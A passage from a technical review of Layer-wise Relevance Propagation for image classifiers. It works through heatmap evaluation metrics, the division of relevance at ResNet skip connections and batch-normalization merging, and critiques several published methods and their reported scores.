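Localization tests need no changes to the image. They compare the heatmap with a mask or box that people have drawn around the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that falls inside. Relevance rank accuracy takes the *K* most relevant pixels, where *K* is the number of pixels in the object, and counts how many of them belong to it:

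$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap GT|}{|GT|}$$

Here *GT*, for ground truth, is the set of pixels in the object. Take a heatmap of 4×4 pixels whose object is the block of four in the middle, in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & \mathbf{6} & \mathbf{3} & 0\\ 0 & \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{1} & 2\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

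The relevances add up to 20, of which 14 lie inside the object, so the mass accuracy is 0.7. The four most relevant pixels have values of 6, 4, 3 and 2, and three of them belong to the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.75.

A uniform map would give every pixel 1.25 units. The object would then hold 5 of the 20 units, for a mass accuracy of 0.25, the same as its share of the area. Its rank accuracy would also be 0.25 on average if ties between pixels are broken at random. To do better than a uniform map, a heatmap therefore has to score above 0.25 here, and above 0.6 for an object that fills 60% of the picture.

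Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the inside-total ratio μ, which counts only positive relevance, and a second version that corrects for the object's size:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu\,\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the whole image. In the example, μ is 0.7 and $\mu_w$ is 0.7 × 16/4 = 2.8. A uniform map always has a $\mu_w$ of 1, which makes the weighted ratio easier to read. Its maximum depends on the object, however: 4 in this example, but 100 for an object that covers 1% of the image. A few small objects can dominate an average.

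The four measures can disagree even about very simple maps:

| Heatmap | Mass accuracy and μ | Rank accuracy | $\mu_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 1 |
| All relevance on one object pixel | 1 | 0.4 on average | 4 |
| 1.3 on each object pixel, 1.2 elsewhere | 0.27 | 1 | 1.06 |

A heatmap that places relevance only on a bird's eye can have perfect mass accuracy but poor rank accuracy. Rank accuracy can be perfect even for a nearly uniform heatmap, if every pixel in the object has slightly more relevance than every pixel outside it.

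Negative relevance causes another complication. If the bottom right pixel of the example were −4 instead of 0, the total would fall to 16 and the mass accuracy would rise to 0.875, while μ would stay at 0.7. With −8, the mass accuracy would be 1.17, so it could no longer be read as a fraction of the total. Pahde and colleagues define the measure with all relevances, but the documentation of Quantus, which they used to compute it, mentions only positive ones, and the two definitions agree only for heatmaps without negative values.

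The main objection to localization tests is that a classifier may use the background. Samek and colleagues give the example of water behind a boat. If the water raised the "boat" logit, a correct heatmap marks the water, which lowers its score. A heatmap that marks the whole boat but not the water gets a perfect score, even though it shows neither the water's effect nor which parts of the boat mattered.

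Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked how far this applied to their two networks, a VGG-16 for ImageNet and a smaller classifier for Pascal VOC. They painted over either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with average colors. Covering the object lowered the true class's logit more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. This supports using localization scores averaged over thousands of images, but it cannot show that the classifier ignored the background in any single image. Painting over parts of a photograph also, again, produces unnatural images.

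The position of the objects can also inflate the scores. Pahde and colleagues point out that most ImageNet objects are near the center of the picture. In the 4×4 example, a map that always marks the middle four pixels would have perfect mass and rank accuracy without using the network. If the object moved to the top left corner, the same map would overlap it in only one pixel and both scores would fall to 0.25. A fixed central blob is therefore a stricter baseline than a uniform map. Pahde and colleagues added Pascal VOC, whose objects are less centered, to address this problem.

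Scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. With a ResNet-18, Pahde and colleagues measured mass accuracies of 0.65 to 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.31 to 0.39 on Pascal VOC. They used boxes for ImageNet and tighter masks for Pascal VOC, so the baseline was probably much lower for Pascal VOC.

### Concentration and stability

Sparseness measures how far a heatmap concentrates its relevance on a few pixels. The usual formula is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n$ are the absolute relevances in increasing order, then

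$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,r_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}$$

The example heatmap has a sparseness of 0.65, compared with 0 for a uniform map and 0.94 for a map with all its relevance on one of the 16 pixels. Samek and colleagues measured something similar by comparing the file sizes of heatmaps saved as images, because noisy images compress poorly and produce larger files.

Neither calculation involves the network, so a sparse map can mark the wrong pixels. When Pahde and colleagues applied the positive-only rule to a DenseNet-121 without first merging its batch normalization into the convolutions, the heatmaps focused on small groups of pixels. Merging reduced sparseness from 0.66 to 0.62 but made the heatmaps more faithful, raising the AOPC from 0.15 to 0.31.

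Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The software adds *n* small random disturbances $\delta_m$ to the image, computes a new heatmap for each and takes either the average or the largest difference:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lVert R(x+\delta_m) - R(x)\rVert, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_m \lVert R(x+\delta_m) - R(x)\rVert$$

Implementations often divide the difference by a second norm to put it on a common scale. Low values are better if the network's output stays about the same. If the disturbance changes the output, a faithful heatmap should change as well. The fixed central blob has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, so stability alone is weak evidence of a good heatmap. The maximum tends to grow with the number of disturbances, so a value from 10 disturbances is hard to compare with one from 20.

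### Comparing the heatmaps of two classes

The random-logit test compares the heatmap for one class, *c*, with the heatmap of the same image for another class, *c′*, drawn at random. A common choice for the comparison is the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small windows *u* and *v* at the same place in the two heatmaps, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2 m_u m_v + C_1)(2 s_{uv} + C_2)}{(m_u^2 + m_v^2 + C_1)(s_u^2 + s_v^2 + C_2)}$$

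where *m* is a window's mean, $s^2$ its variance, $s_{uv}$ the covariance of the two, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The score of the pair is the average over all windows. Because SSIM depends on the size of the numbers, Pahde and colleagues divide each heatmap by its root mean square beforehand.

A score near 1 on this test means that the heatmap hardly depends on the class. The scale is easy to misread because Pahde and colleagues and the Quantus documentation both describe the test as a distance, which would make high values a sign of different heatmaps. But the Quantus tutorial runs the test with SSIM, a similarity measure, and the documentation for the *Random Logit Metric* in Xplique, another toolbox, states that 1 means identical heatmaps and that lower is better. The published results fit this reading, since Pahde and colleagues mark low values as desirable and attribute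 a rise in the score to heatmaps becoming more similar.

High similarity is not always a fault, because similar classes can share the same evidence. Pahde and colleagues noticed that scores tended to rise when heatmaps focused more closely on the object, and they advise interpreting the scores with caution. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise would also have a similarity near zero, so a low score does not guarantee that the heatmaps are meaningful. A related test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes.

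### Do the tests agree?

Pahde and colleagues compared LRP rules on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. With batch normalization merged into the convolutions, using α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer gave the most stable heatmaps. Switching only the final linear layer to the epsilon rule gave the highest AOPC and rank accuracy and the lowest similarity between classes. Using α = 2 and β = −1 in the convolutions, again with epsilon in the linear layer, gave the sparsest heatmaps and the highest mass accuracy.

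Some of this disagreement is harmless, because stability and localization are different properties. But mass accuracy and rank accuracy both measure localization on the same masks, and the α = 2 setting ranks first on mass accuracy and last on rank accuracy. This is probably because the setting concentrates relevance on a few strong pixels, like the one-pixel map in the table. The AOPC values, from 0.23 to 0.25, were too close to show which setting was best.

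Pahde and colleagues got a similar result from a larger search. They tried 2,592 combinations of γ values on a VGG-13, half of them with merged batch normalization. Faithfulness, localization and sparseness were each best with a different combination, but all three improved with a large γ in the layers nearest the pixels.

Quantus' *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (2024) says that different measures often give conflicting results, and it introduces a second library, MetaQuantus, for testing the measures themselves. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, still lists the variety of evaluation methods as a key research gap and a barrier to standard measures.

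## How does relevance pass through a skip connection?

A bottleneck block ends by adding the output of its skip connection to the output of its residual branch, and LRP has to divide the relevance of the sum between the two. This is easy if both outputs are positive. But if the skip connection outputs 3 and the residual branch outputs −2, the sum is 1, and there are at least four plausible ways to divide its relevance. All four conserve relevance, so we have to choose between them using some other criterion.

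### Backwards through one block

Let $h_s$ be the output of the skip connection in one grid cell and channel, and $h_m$ the output of the residual branch in the same place. The block's output is

$$y = \max(0,\; h_s + h_m)$$

When LRP reaches a residual block, the block's output has relevance $R$. The final ReLU passes $R$ back unchanged. At the addition, LRP splits $R$ into $R_s$ for the skip connection and $R_m$ for the residual branch, and propagates them back separately.

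In 12 of the 16 blocks, the skip connection is an unchanged copy, so $R_s$ goes straight to the same cell and channel of the block's input. $R_m$ goes back through three convolutions, each with its own propagation rule. The middle one has a 3×3 window, so $R_m$ spreads over nine cells and all input channels. In the second block of the network, that makes 9 × 256 = 2,304 numbers. Each input then adds up what it receives from both paths:

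$$R_x = R_{x \leftarrow s} + R_{x \leftarrow m}$$

The result is the relevance of the previous block's output, and LRP repeats the same steps there.

In the 12 blocks where the skip connection passes its input on unchanged, its value is never negative, because the input comes from the ReLU at the end of the previous block. The residual branch can output negative values, since there is no ReLU between its last convolution and the addition. So when the two values have opposite signs, the convolutions have lowered the value from the skip connection.

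### Four ways to divide the relevance

The share of the skip connection is one of

$$\frac{h_s}{h_s+h_m}, \qquad \frac{h_s^+}{h_s^+ + h_m^+}, \qquad \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}$$

where $h^+$ is the output if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the residual branch gets the rest. For a relevance of 1, the shares are:

| Split | Outputs 3 and −2 | Outputs 3 and 2 | Outputs 3 and 0 |
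|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 and −2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Positive-only | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Absolute-value | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |

The proportional split is LRP's basic rule, because an addition is a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and no bias. The split gives both paths the same ratio of relevance to activation, $R/(h_s+h_m)$, just as an addition passes the gradient unchanged to both inputs. If every other layer also uses the basic rule, the heatmap is still pixel value times gradient, as in a network without skip connections.

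The absolute amount of relevance grows at the addition when its two inputs have opposite signs. If the skip connection and the branch output 3 and −2, the addition splits one unit of relevance into 3 and −2, an absolute total of five. If they output 3 and −2.9, it splits one unit into 30 and −29. Only some of this cancels where the paths meet again at the block's input, because the skip connection returns its part to a single number while the branch spreads its part over thousands. If each of the 16 additions increased the absolute total by half, the total would be about 657 times as large at the end. The epsilon rule limits the growth but loses some relevance. The gamma rule doesn't help, because both weights are 1 and it strengthens them equally.

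The positive-only split prevents the magnitude of relevance from growing. Where the convolutions lowered an activation, it gives all the relevance to the skip connection and none to the residual branch, so the heatmap doesn't show their effect.

Splitting relevance equally between the two paths is simpler still, but it ignores how much each path contributed. A branch that outputs 0 gets as much relevance as the skip connection. Over 16 blocks, only 1/65,536 of the relevance would travel back through skip connections alone, regardless of what the network computed.

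The absolute-value split takes the size of the outputs into account and never passes on more relevance than it receives. However, it ignores their sign, so −2 counts the same as 2. The residual branch gets a positive relevance of 0.4 even though it lowered the activation from 3 to 1.

The effect on the block's input also depends on the rule inside the residual branch. Suppose the block has two inputs, A = 3 and B = 1. The skip connection copies A, and the three convolutions together compute B − A, which is −2. The output is then A + B − A, or simply B. Setting A to zero changes nothing, while setting B to zero reduces the output to zero, so a good division should give B the whole unit. The combinations lead to these relevances for A and B:

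| Split at the addition | Basic rule in the branch | Positive-only rule in the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 and 1 | 3 and −2 |
| Positive-only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Equal halves | 1.25 and −0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Absolute-value | 1.2 and −0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Whether a split works depends on the propagation rule used inside the branch. Only the proportional split with the basic rule assigns relevance correctly in this block. With the positive-only rule, the same split gives B a relevance of −2, because the rule passes the branch's negative relevance to B, the only input that raised the branch's output. Splitting relevance equally or by absolute value sends positive relevance into a branch with a negative output, and the basic rule then reverses the signs. With the positive-only rule, these two splits at least give B a positive share.

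### Skip connections with a 1×1 convolution

In the first block of each group, the skip connection contains a 1×1 convolution, so its output can be negative too. If it is −1 and the residual branch outputs 2, the proportional split gives them shares of −1 and 2, the positive-only split 0 and 1, and the absolute-value split ⅓ and ⅔. The 1×1 convolution mixes all the input channels of a cell, so the skip connection's share, $R_s$, must then be divided among those channels. The usual propagation rules for convolutions can do this.

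In three of the four blocks, this convolution also halves the height and width of the grid by reading only every second row and column. The second group receives a grid of 56×56 cells, and its first skip connection reads only 28×28 of them. Relevance returning through the skip connection can reach only this quarter of the cells, so the rest receive relevance only through the residual branch. If the skip connection carries much of the relevance, the heatmap can show a regular grid of dots, though the earlier layers blur them. The dots are 8 pixels apart for this group and 16 or 32 pixels apart for the later ones.

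*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) attributes most of the artifacts in ResNet heatmaps to this step. Otsuki and colleagues also found a grid pattern in a heatmap for the class "beacon" that used the absolute-value split. Splitting relevance into equal halves gave a more scattered heatmap for the same photograph. Otsuki and colleagues don't identify the cause of the grid, but the skipped cells would explain it if the absolute-value split sends more relevance through these skip connections than equal halves do.

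### Two splits tested on ImageNet

In 2024, Otsuki and colleagues compared splitting relevance equally between the skip connection and the residual branch with splitting it in proportion to the absolute values of their outputs. Their method uses the positive-only rule in the convolutions, pooling layers and linear layer, and passes relevance unchanged through ReLUs and batch normalization. They prefer absolute values because, where the skip connection copies the block's input unchanged, the residual branch's output is the change that the block's weights make to that input. On this view, a large change in either direction is a large contribution. This is a reasonable measure of how much a block did, but it doesn't distinguish between raising an activation and lowering it.

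One argument for giving an unchanged skip connection no relevance is that it only copies its input. But if the skip connection outputs 3 and the residual branch outputs −2, the residual branch would then receive the whole unit of relevance, even though it lowered the sum.

The final method uses absolute-value shares at all 16 additions. In the conservation check on 100 images, the relevance added up to the predicted probability at the pixels and at the inputs of the first and last blocks. This confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it doesn't show which split is better, because any two shares that add up to one would pass the check.

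The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a pretrained ResNet-50. Otsuki and colleagues put zeros in place of missing pixels and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. In percentage points, the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value split | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Score-CAM | 48.8 | 13.3 | 35.5 |
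| LRP baseline | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 |

Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and enlarges the resulting 7×7 map to the size of the photograph. Score-CAM weights the same channels differently. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The new method's lead of 17.4 points over Grad-CAM comes mostly from deletion, where a detailed map can mark the important pixels without their surroundings. On photographs of 200 bird species, with a ResNet-50 trained for them, the difference was 58.2 for the new method, 45.7 for Score-CAM and again 1.1 for the LRP baseline.

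Many heatmaps were weak despite the higher averages. In Otsuki and colleagues' error analysis, the heatmaps for 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average. The team examined the 100 lowest-scoring heatmaps and judged that 40 marked too small an area, 25 too large an area and 35 the wrong area.

A further experiment varied the split and the treatment of unchanged skip connections:

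| Split | Relevance through unchanged copies | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | no | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Equal halves | yes | 55.3 | 3.6 | 51.7 |
| Absolute-value | no | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Absolute-value | yes | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

Sending relevance through the unchanged copies and splitting it by absolute values help mainly in combination. The first adds just 0.7 points when relevance is split into equal halves, and the second adds nothing if the copies get no relevance. Otsuki and colleagues conclude that the first matters more, because the score falls by 3.5 points without it and by 2.8 when equal halves replace absolute values. But these differences are small and come from a single run without error estimates. Even the variant that ignores 12 of the 16 skip connections scores 51.0, well above Grad-CAM, so the split explains little of the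 method's success.

### How rounding raised the score

Much more of the success comes from a step after LRP has finished. Otsuki and colleagues found that their heatmaps concentrated too strongly on irrelevant regions, so they rounded the relevances down to a few levels. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the level of a pixel is

$$\left\lfloor 8\,\frac{R_p - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

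where the brackets mean rounding down. Their example is a photograph of a ping-pong ball, where rounding removes faint relevance from the player's arm and racket. On ImageNet, it raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 37.6 to 51.0.

This gain is odd, because insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and rounding cannot reverse that order. For example, in a heatmap that ranges from 0 to 0.8, four pixels with relevances of 0.38, 0.31, 0.07 and 0.01 have levels of 3, 3, 0 and 0 after rounding. The first two still come before the last two, but each pair is now tied. The whole 13.4-point gain must therefore come from the order in which the program processes tied pixels.

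The paper sorts the pixels from high to low but gives no rule for ties. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, which for an image usually means row by row from the top. If a few pixels have extreme relevances, most of the picture falls into one or two levels, and the test would then restore it in solid stripes instead of scattered dots. A photograph with a solid part showing is probably more like the network's usual input than one with the same number of pixels scattered over it. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the scores, since insertion gained 10.1 points and deletion only 3.3.

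The tie-breaking order, whatever it was, did better than the heatmap's own fine-grained ranking. Either that ranking was mostly noise or the new order had an advantage unrelated to relevance. Breaking ties at random would help distinguish these explanations, and rounding every method's heatmaps would make the comparison fairer. Otsuki and colleagues report neither test.

The extreme relevances may come from the first convolution. The paper's positive-only formula keeps the positive weights and multiplies them by the inputs. When the inputs come from a ReLU, none of these contributions are negative. But the first convolution's inputs are normalized pixels, which can be negative, so the contributions can nearly cancel and leave a small denominator.

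The score without rounding, 37.6, is almost the same as Grad-CAM's 37.1, but it does not belong to the final method. The scores after rounding match those of the variants that send no relevance through unchanged copies. If rounding adds as much to the final method's score, that score would be about 41 without rounding, and the lead over Grad-CAM would be four points instead of 17. Rounding also breaks conservation, since the pixel relevances add up to the predicted probability only before this step.

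An earlier version of the method, in *C3-LRP* (Doublet, Otsuki and colleagues, 2024), depended even more on such processing. It treated each bottleneck block as a single layer and gave every input its value times the gradient of the block's output, divided by that output. This amounts to the proportional split with the basic rule in the branch, so apart from ε and an overall factor, the heatmap is again pixel value times gradient. The method then shrank the heatmap to 28×28 cells, kept only the overlap between its largest outlined region and its largest connected region, and enlarged the result. On the bird photographs, this processing raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 23.2, below Grad-CAM's 31.0, to 66.8.

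### Which LRP was the baseline?

According to their supplement, Otsuki and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the LRP baseline. This may explain its score of 1.1, which otherwise seems to suggest that ordinary LRP is almost useless on a ResNet-50. With a small ε in every layer, the epsilon rule nearly reproduces pixel value times gradient, which is known to be noisy in deep networks. Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies gradients by pixel values, scored close to zero too.

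The choice of rule does not explain everything, however. A second baseline, which used the epsilon rule only after the eighth block and the positive-only rule before it, also scored 1.1. When Otsuki and colleagues combined the same mixture of rules with their own method, the score rose from 54.5 to 64.4. They call this a slight improvement, but 9.9 points is about three and a half times the 2.8-point difference between the two splits. The higher score also came from pairing absolute-value shares with something close to the basic rule, a combination that reversed the signs in the two-input block. Evidently the sign reversal either has little effect on the insertion and deletion scores or matters less in a real network.

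Something other than the propagation rules must therefore explain the difference between 1.1 and 64.4. The supplement does not describe how the baseline handled the additions. It may have counted relevance twice. Iida, Otsuki and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for a network that detects road cracks. They pointed out that if a program propagates relevance through a branching network without dividing it between the branches, it counts several layers' contributions more than once.

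Double counting, where both paths receive the full relevance at every addition, would break conservation but change only the scale of the heatmap. Each addition would double the relevance compared with an equal split. Every route from the logit to a pixel crosses all 16 additions, so every pixel would end up with exactly 65,536 times the relevance it gets from equal splits. The ranking of the pixels would stay the same, and so would the insertion and deletion scores. With the positive-only rule and rounding, equal splits scored 51.7. A score of 1.1 therefore probably has causes other than double counting, such as the absence of rounding or the way the baseline handled batch normalization.

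Otsuki and colleagues also claim too much when they write that traditional LRP "lacks support for models with residual connections". In the same paper, they accept that the original method can handle skip connections that copy their input unchanged, and they limit the difficulty to those that change its size. But those contain an ordinary convolution, to which their own method applies the positive-only rule.

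Researchers had applied LRP to ResNets before Otsuki and colleagues did. Pahde and colleagues had published ways to rewrite the blocks of ResNets and DenseNets for LRP, chiefly by merging batch normalization into the convolutions, and had compared several rules on a ResNet-50. Nyiri and Gibaru refer to ResNet-50 heatmaps in a 2021 paper by Jung, Han and Choi. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (January 2024), Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli used LRP while training ResNets and DenseNets. Their procedure computes heatmaps for each batch of images and penalizes the network for relevance in the background. Otsuki and colleagues add an explicit comparison of ways to split relevance at the addition. They do not compare their method with LRP on a ResNet-50 with merged batch normalization, so its advantage over the earlier implementations is unknown.

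### Normalizing both paths

Nyiri and Gibaru try to avoid small denominators altogether. In their method, Relative LRP, the number of inputs $M_j$ replaces the neuron's total in the basic rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{M_j}\,R_j$$

Each layer also has a scaling factor, but there is no parameter to tune. Under the basic rule, the neuron with nearly cancelling contributions of 2, −1 and −0.9 turned a relevance of 1.5 into 30, −15 and −13.5. It now sends out 1, −0.5 and −0.45 before the layer's scaling.

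The method gives up exact conservation of relevance to gain this stability. Nyiri and Gibaru state that it conserves relevance up to a factor, but the factor differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron above passes on a total of only 0.05 of its 1.5 units, whereas one with contributions of 2, −1 and 0.5 passes on 0.75. Neurons with small totals therefore lose influence, much as they do under the epsilon rule.

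In a bottleneck block, the formula creates a mismatch between the paths. An unchanged copy returns its relevance at full size, while the residual branch rescales it in each of three convolutions. Nyiri and Gibaru found that simply adding the two results produced visible artifacts. They therefore rescale each path so that the relevance leaving it at the block's input has the same total as the relevance that entered it at the addition:

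$$R_x = R_{x \leftarrow s}\,\frac{\sum R_s}{\sum R_{x \leftarrow s}} + R_{x \leftarrow m}\,\frac{\sum R_m}{\sum R_{x \leftarrow m}}$$

Each sum covers all the neurons at its end of the path. Suppose the skip connection receives a total relevance of 0.6 and the residual branch 0.4, and the branch returns 0.003 to one input and −0.001 to another. These add up to 0.002 rather than 0.4, so the method multiplies both by 200, which gives 0.6 and −0.2. Adding the 0.6 from the skip connection brings the total back to 1.

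Here the method divides by a sum that can be close to zero. If the branch had returned 0.5 and −0.498, their sum would still be 0.002 and the rescaled values would be 100 and −99.6. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that skip connections are the exception to their rule against dividing by small values. Rescaling also cannot send relevance to the cells that a 1×1 convolution skips. It keeps one path from dominating the other, which should make a grid pattern fainter, but they do not measure how much it improves the heatmaps. They also do not specify how relevance divides between the two paths at the addition, so the method still needs one of the splits.

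Nyiri and Gibaru tested relative LRP on ResNet-50 with 2,000 images, two for each class, from a synthetic version of ImageNet. They kept a percentage of the pixels, chosen by absolute relevance, set the rest to zero and measured how accurately the network classified the images. Relative LRP did better than the alpha-beta rule, both with α = β = ½ and with α = 2 and β = −1. These are weak baselines, since the first setting can give positive relevance to inputs that lowered a neuron's total. Nyiri and Gibaru did not compare relative LRP with the positive-only rule.

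Nyiri and Gibaru left out the epsilon rule because its relevances overflowed on ResNet-50 unless ε was greater than 1, and such a large ε gave poor heatmaps. Overflow is to be expected if relevance of opposite signs grows from block to block. But Bassi and colleagues base their training on the epsilon rule and say it keeps the process stable even in very deep networks, so the overflow may come more from one implementation than from skip connections in general.

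## What happens at batch normalization, in ResNets and in DenseNets?

The small residual block that computes A + (B − A) outputs B, whatever the value of A. LRP would give B all the relevance in a network that copied B directly, but in the residual block, several combinations of rules gave some or all of it to A. An LRP heatmap therefore depends on how a network computes its output, as well as on what function it computes. Because of batch normalization, this problem occurs at every convolution in a ResNet-50.

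### Same function, different heatmaps

An explanation method has implementation invariance if it gives the same heatmap for any two networks that compute the same function. Pahde and colleagues take this requirement from a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. A plain gradient satisfies it, because a function's slope doesn't depend on how a program computes the function. So do Integrated Gradients and methods that use only a network's outputs. LRP generally doesn't satisfy it. Pahde and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Montavon in which two implementations of one function received very different relevance scores.

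If every layer, including the normalization layers, uses the basic LRP rule, the heatmap equals pixel value times gradient. It then depends only on the function the network computes, not on how that function is split into layers. But this heatmap is noisy in deep networks, and the rules that reduce the noise make the result depend on the split again.

Batch normalization complicates LRP because it follows a convolution with no ReLU in between. In a trained network both layers are linear, so a single convolution could replace them. LRP can propagate relevance through this merged convolution in one step or through the two layers in turn. The results may differ if the rule treats positive and negative contributions differently, because a contribution that raises the convolution's output can lower the output of the batch normalization.

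### Merging normalization into the convolution

Let $g_j$ be the fixed scale that batch normalization applies to output channel *j*, and $c_j$ its fixed shift. For a convolution with inputs $a_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$, the output after normalization is

$$y_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big) + c_j = \sum_i a_i\,(g_j w_{ij}) + (g_j b_j + c_j)$$

The right-hand side is again a convolution, with the weights and bias

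$$w'_{ij} = g_j w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = g_j b_j + c_j = g_j (b_j - m_j) + \beta_j$$

where $m_j$ is the frozen mean of the channel and $\beta_j$ the constant that normalization learned in training. Both layers treat every position in a channel alike, so one new set of weights and one new bias per channel are enough.

Replacing the pair with this single convolution is the main form of canonization, which means rewriting a network into an equivalent one without layers that LRP handles badly. It can remove all 53 normalization layers of a ResNet-50, one per convolution, without changing the logits, apart from rounding errors.

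### When merging changes the heatmap

A positive scale alone has no effect under most rules, because it multiplies a neuron's contributions and their total by the same number, so every input keeps its share. The epsilon rule is an exception if ε stays fixed, because the scale changes how much relevance a neuron passes on. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a total of 1.5 passes on 75% of its relevance, but after a scale of 10 its total is 15 and it passes on about 97%. Other changes in the heatmap come from shifts and negative scales.

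For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 1 and −1 has contributions of 1 and −2, so the convolution outputs −1. If batch normalization has a scale of −2 and no shift, the final output is 2. The merged weights are −2 and 2, so the contributions become −2 and 4, and only the second input raised the output. With the merged weights, the positive-only rule gives all the relevance to the second input. With the original weights, it gives all the relevance to the first input, which lowered the final output.

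If the same neuron instead has a scale of 1 and a shift of 3, its output is again 2, but the first input contributes 1, the second −2 and the shift 3. Ordinary values can produce such a shift because normalization subtracts the channel's mean. A channel with a mean of −3 has a shift of 3 if its scale is 1 and β is 0.

For an output relevance of 2, the two inputs receive:

| Normalization | Rule in the convolution | Scale −2, no shift | Scale 1, shift 3 |
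|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance passes unchanged | Basic | −2 and 4 | −2 and 4 |
| Basic rule | Basic | −2 and 4 | 1 and −2 |
| Merged | Basic | −2 and 4 | 1 and −2 |
| Relevance passes unchanged | Positive-only | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Basic rule | Positive-only | 2 and 0 | −1 and 0 |
| Merged | Positive-only | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 |

When the convolution uses the basic rule, a negative scale in batch normalization doesn't affect the result, because it cancels in the fraction. The shift causes errors if relevance passes through normalization unchanged. For example, the convolution then divides a relevance of 2 by its own total of −1, which gives both inputs the wrong sign. With the positive-only rule, a negative scale also causes problems unless the convolution and normalization are merged into one layer.

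Conservation is a poor test of how relevance should pass through batch normalization. Passing relevance through unchanged always conserves it, even where both signs are wrong. Merging moves the shift into the bias, which absorbs relevance. In the third row of the table, the inputs get a total of −1 and the bias gets 3. Otsuki and colleagues pass relevance through batch normalization unchanged, so their successful conservation check does not show that this is correct.

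Using the merged network is better justified because a neuron's ReLU acts on the value after normalization, and the merged weights determine how each input changes that value. How much this matters in a ResNet-50 depends on how often scales are negative and shifts are large, which Pahde and colleagues don't report.

### Rules that leave the layer in place

Some programs cannot easily rewrite a network, so they need a rule for normalization itself, and the epsilon rule is a common workaround. With a small ε, it behaves like the basic rule in the table, so it gives the same result as merging the layers if the convolution also uses the basic rule. If the convolution uses the positive-only rule, however, an input that raised the output can receive negative relevance. In the example with a shift of 3, normalization sends back a relevance of −1, and the convolution assigns all of it to the only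 input that contributed positively.

The absolute-value split from the skip connections avoids this sign change. If *x* is the convolution's output, it would send back the share

$$\frac{|g x|}{|g x| + |c|}$$

and leave the rest to the shift. In the example, the convolution receives a quarter of the relevance, or 0.5, and the positive-only rule passes it to the first input, as in the merged network. But with the basic rule the inputs get −0.5 and 1, so both signs are wrong again.

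No such rule can correct for a negative scale when the convolution passes relevance only through positive contributions, because the convolution's rule still uses the signs the contributions had before scaling. That rule would also have to change, so that the negative contributions share the relevance in every channel with a negative scale. Without a bias or shift, this gives the same result as merging the batch normalization into the convolution, which flips those signs automatically.

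Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison between merging batch normalization and passing relevance through it unchanged, in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), using the z-B rule for the first layer and the positive-only rule for the rest. The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutions, each directly followed by normalization, and classified 93.8% of the test images correctly.

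Guillemot and colleagues found that merging gave better heatmaps in convolutional networks. Their evidence is weak, though, because they compared the heatmaps by eye and expected a good one to mark the pixels a person would mark.

Merging the layers did not improve the heatmaps for Guillemot and colleagues' fully connected digit classifiers. The networks with normalization produced heatmaps that marked the whole center of the image either way. All the digit classifiers were at least 97% accurate, so poor classification was not the cause. Guillemot and colleagues suggest that the digits' fixed position may be the cause, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar network without normalization gave good heatmaps for the same digits.

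Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022) ran the first quantitative test two years later. In *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization*, they report that merging improved LRP heatmaps for a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, both with batch normalization.

### Relevance in a DenseNet

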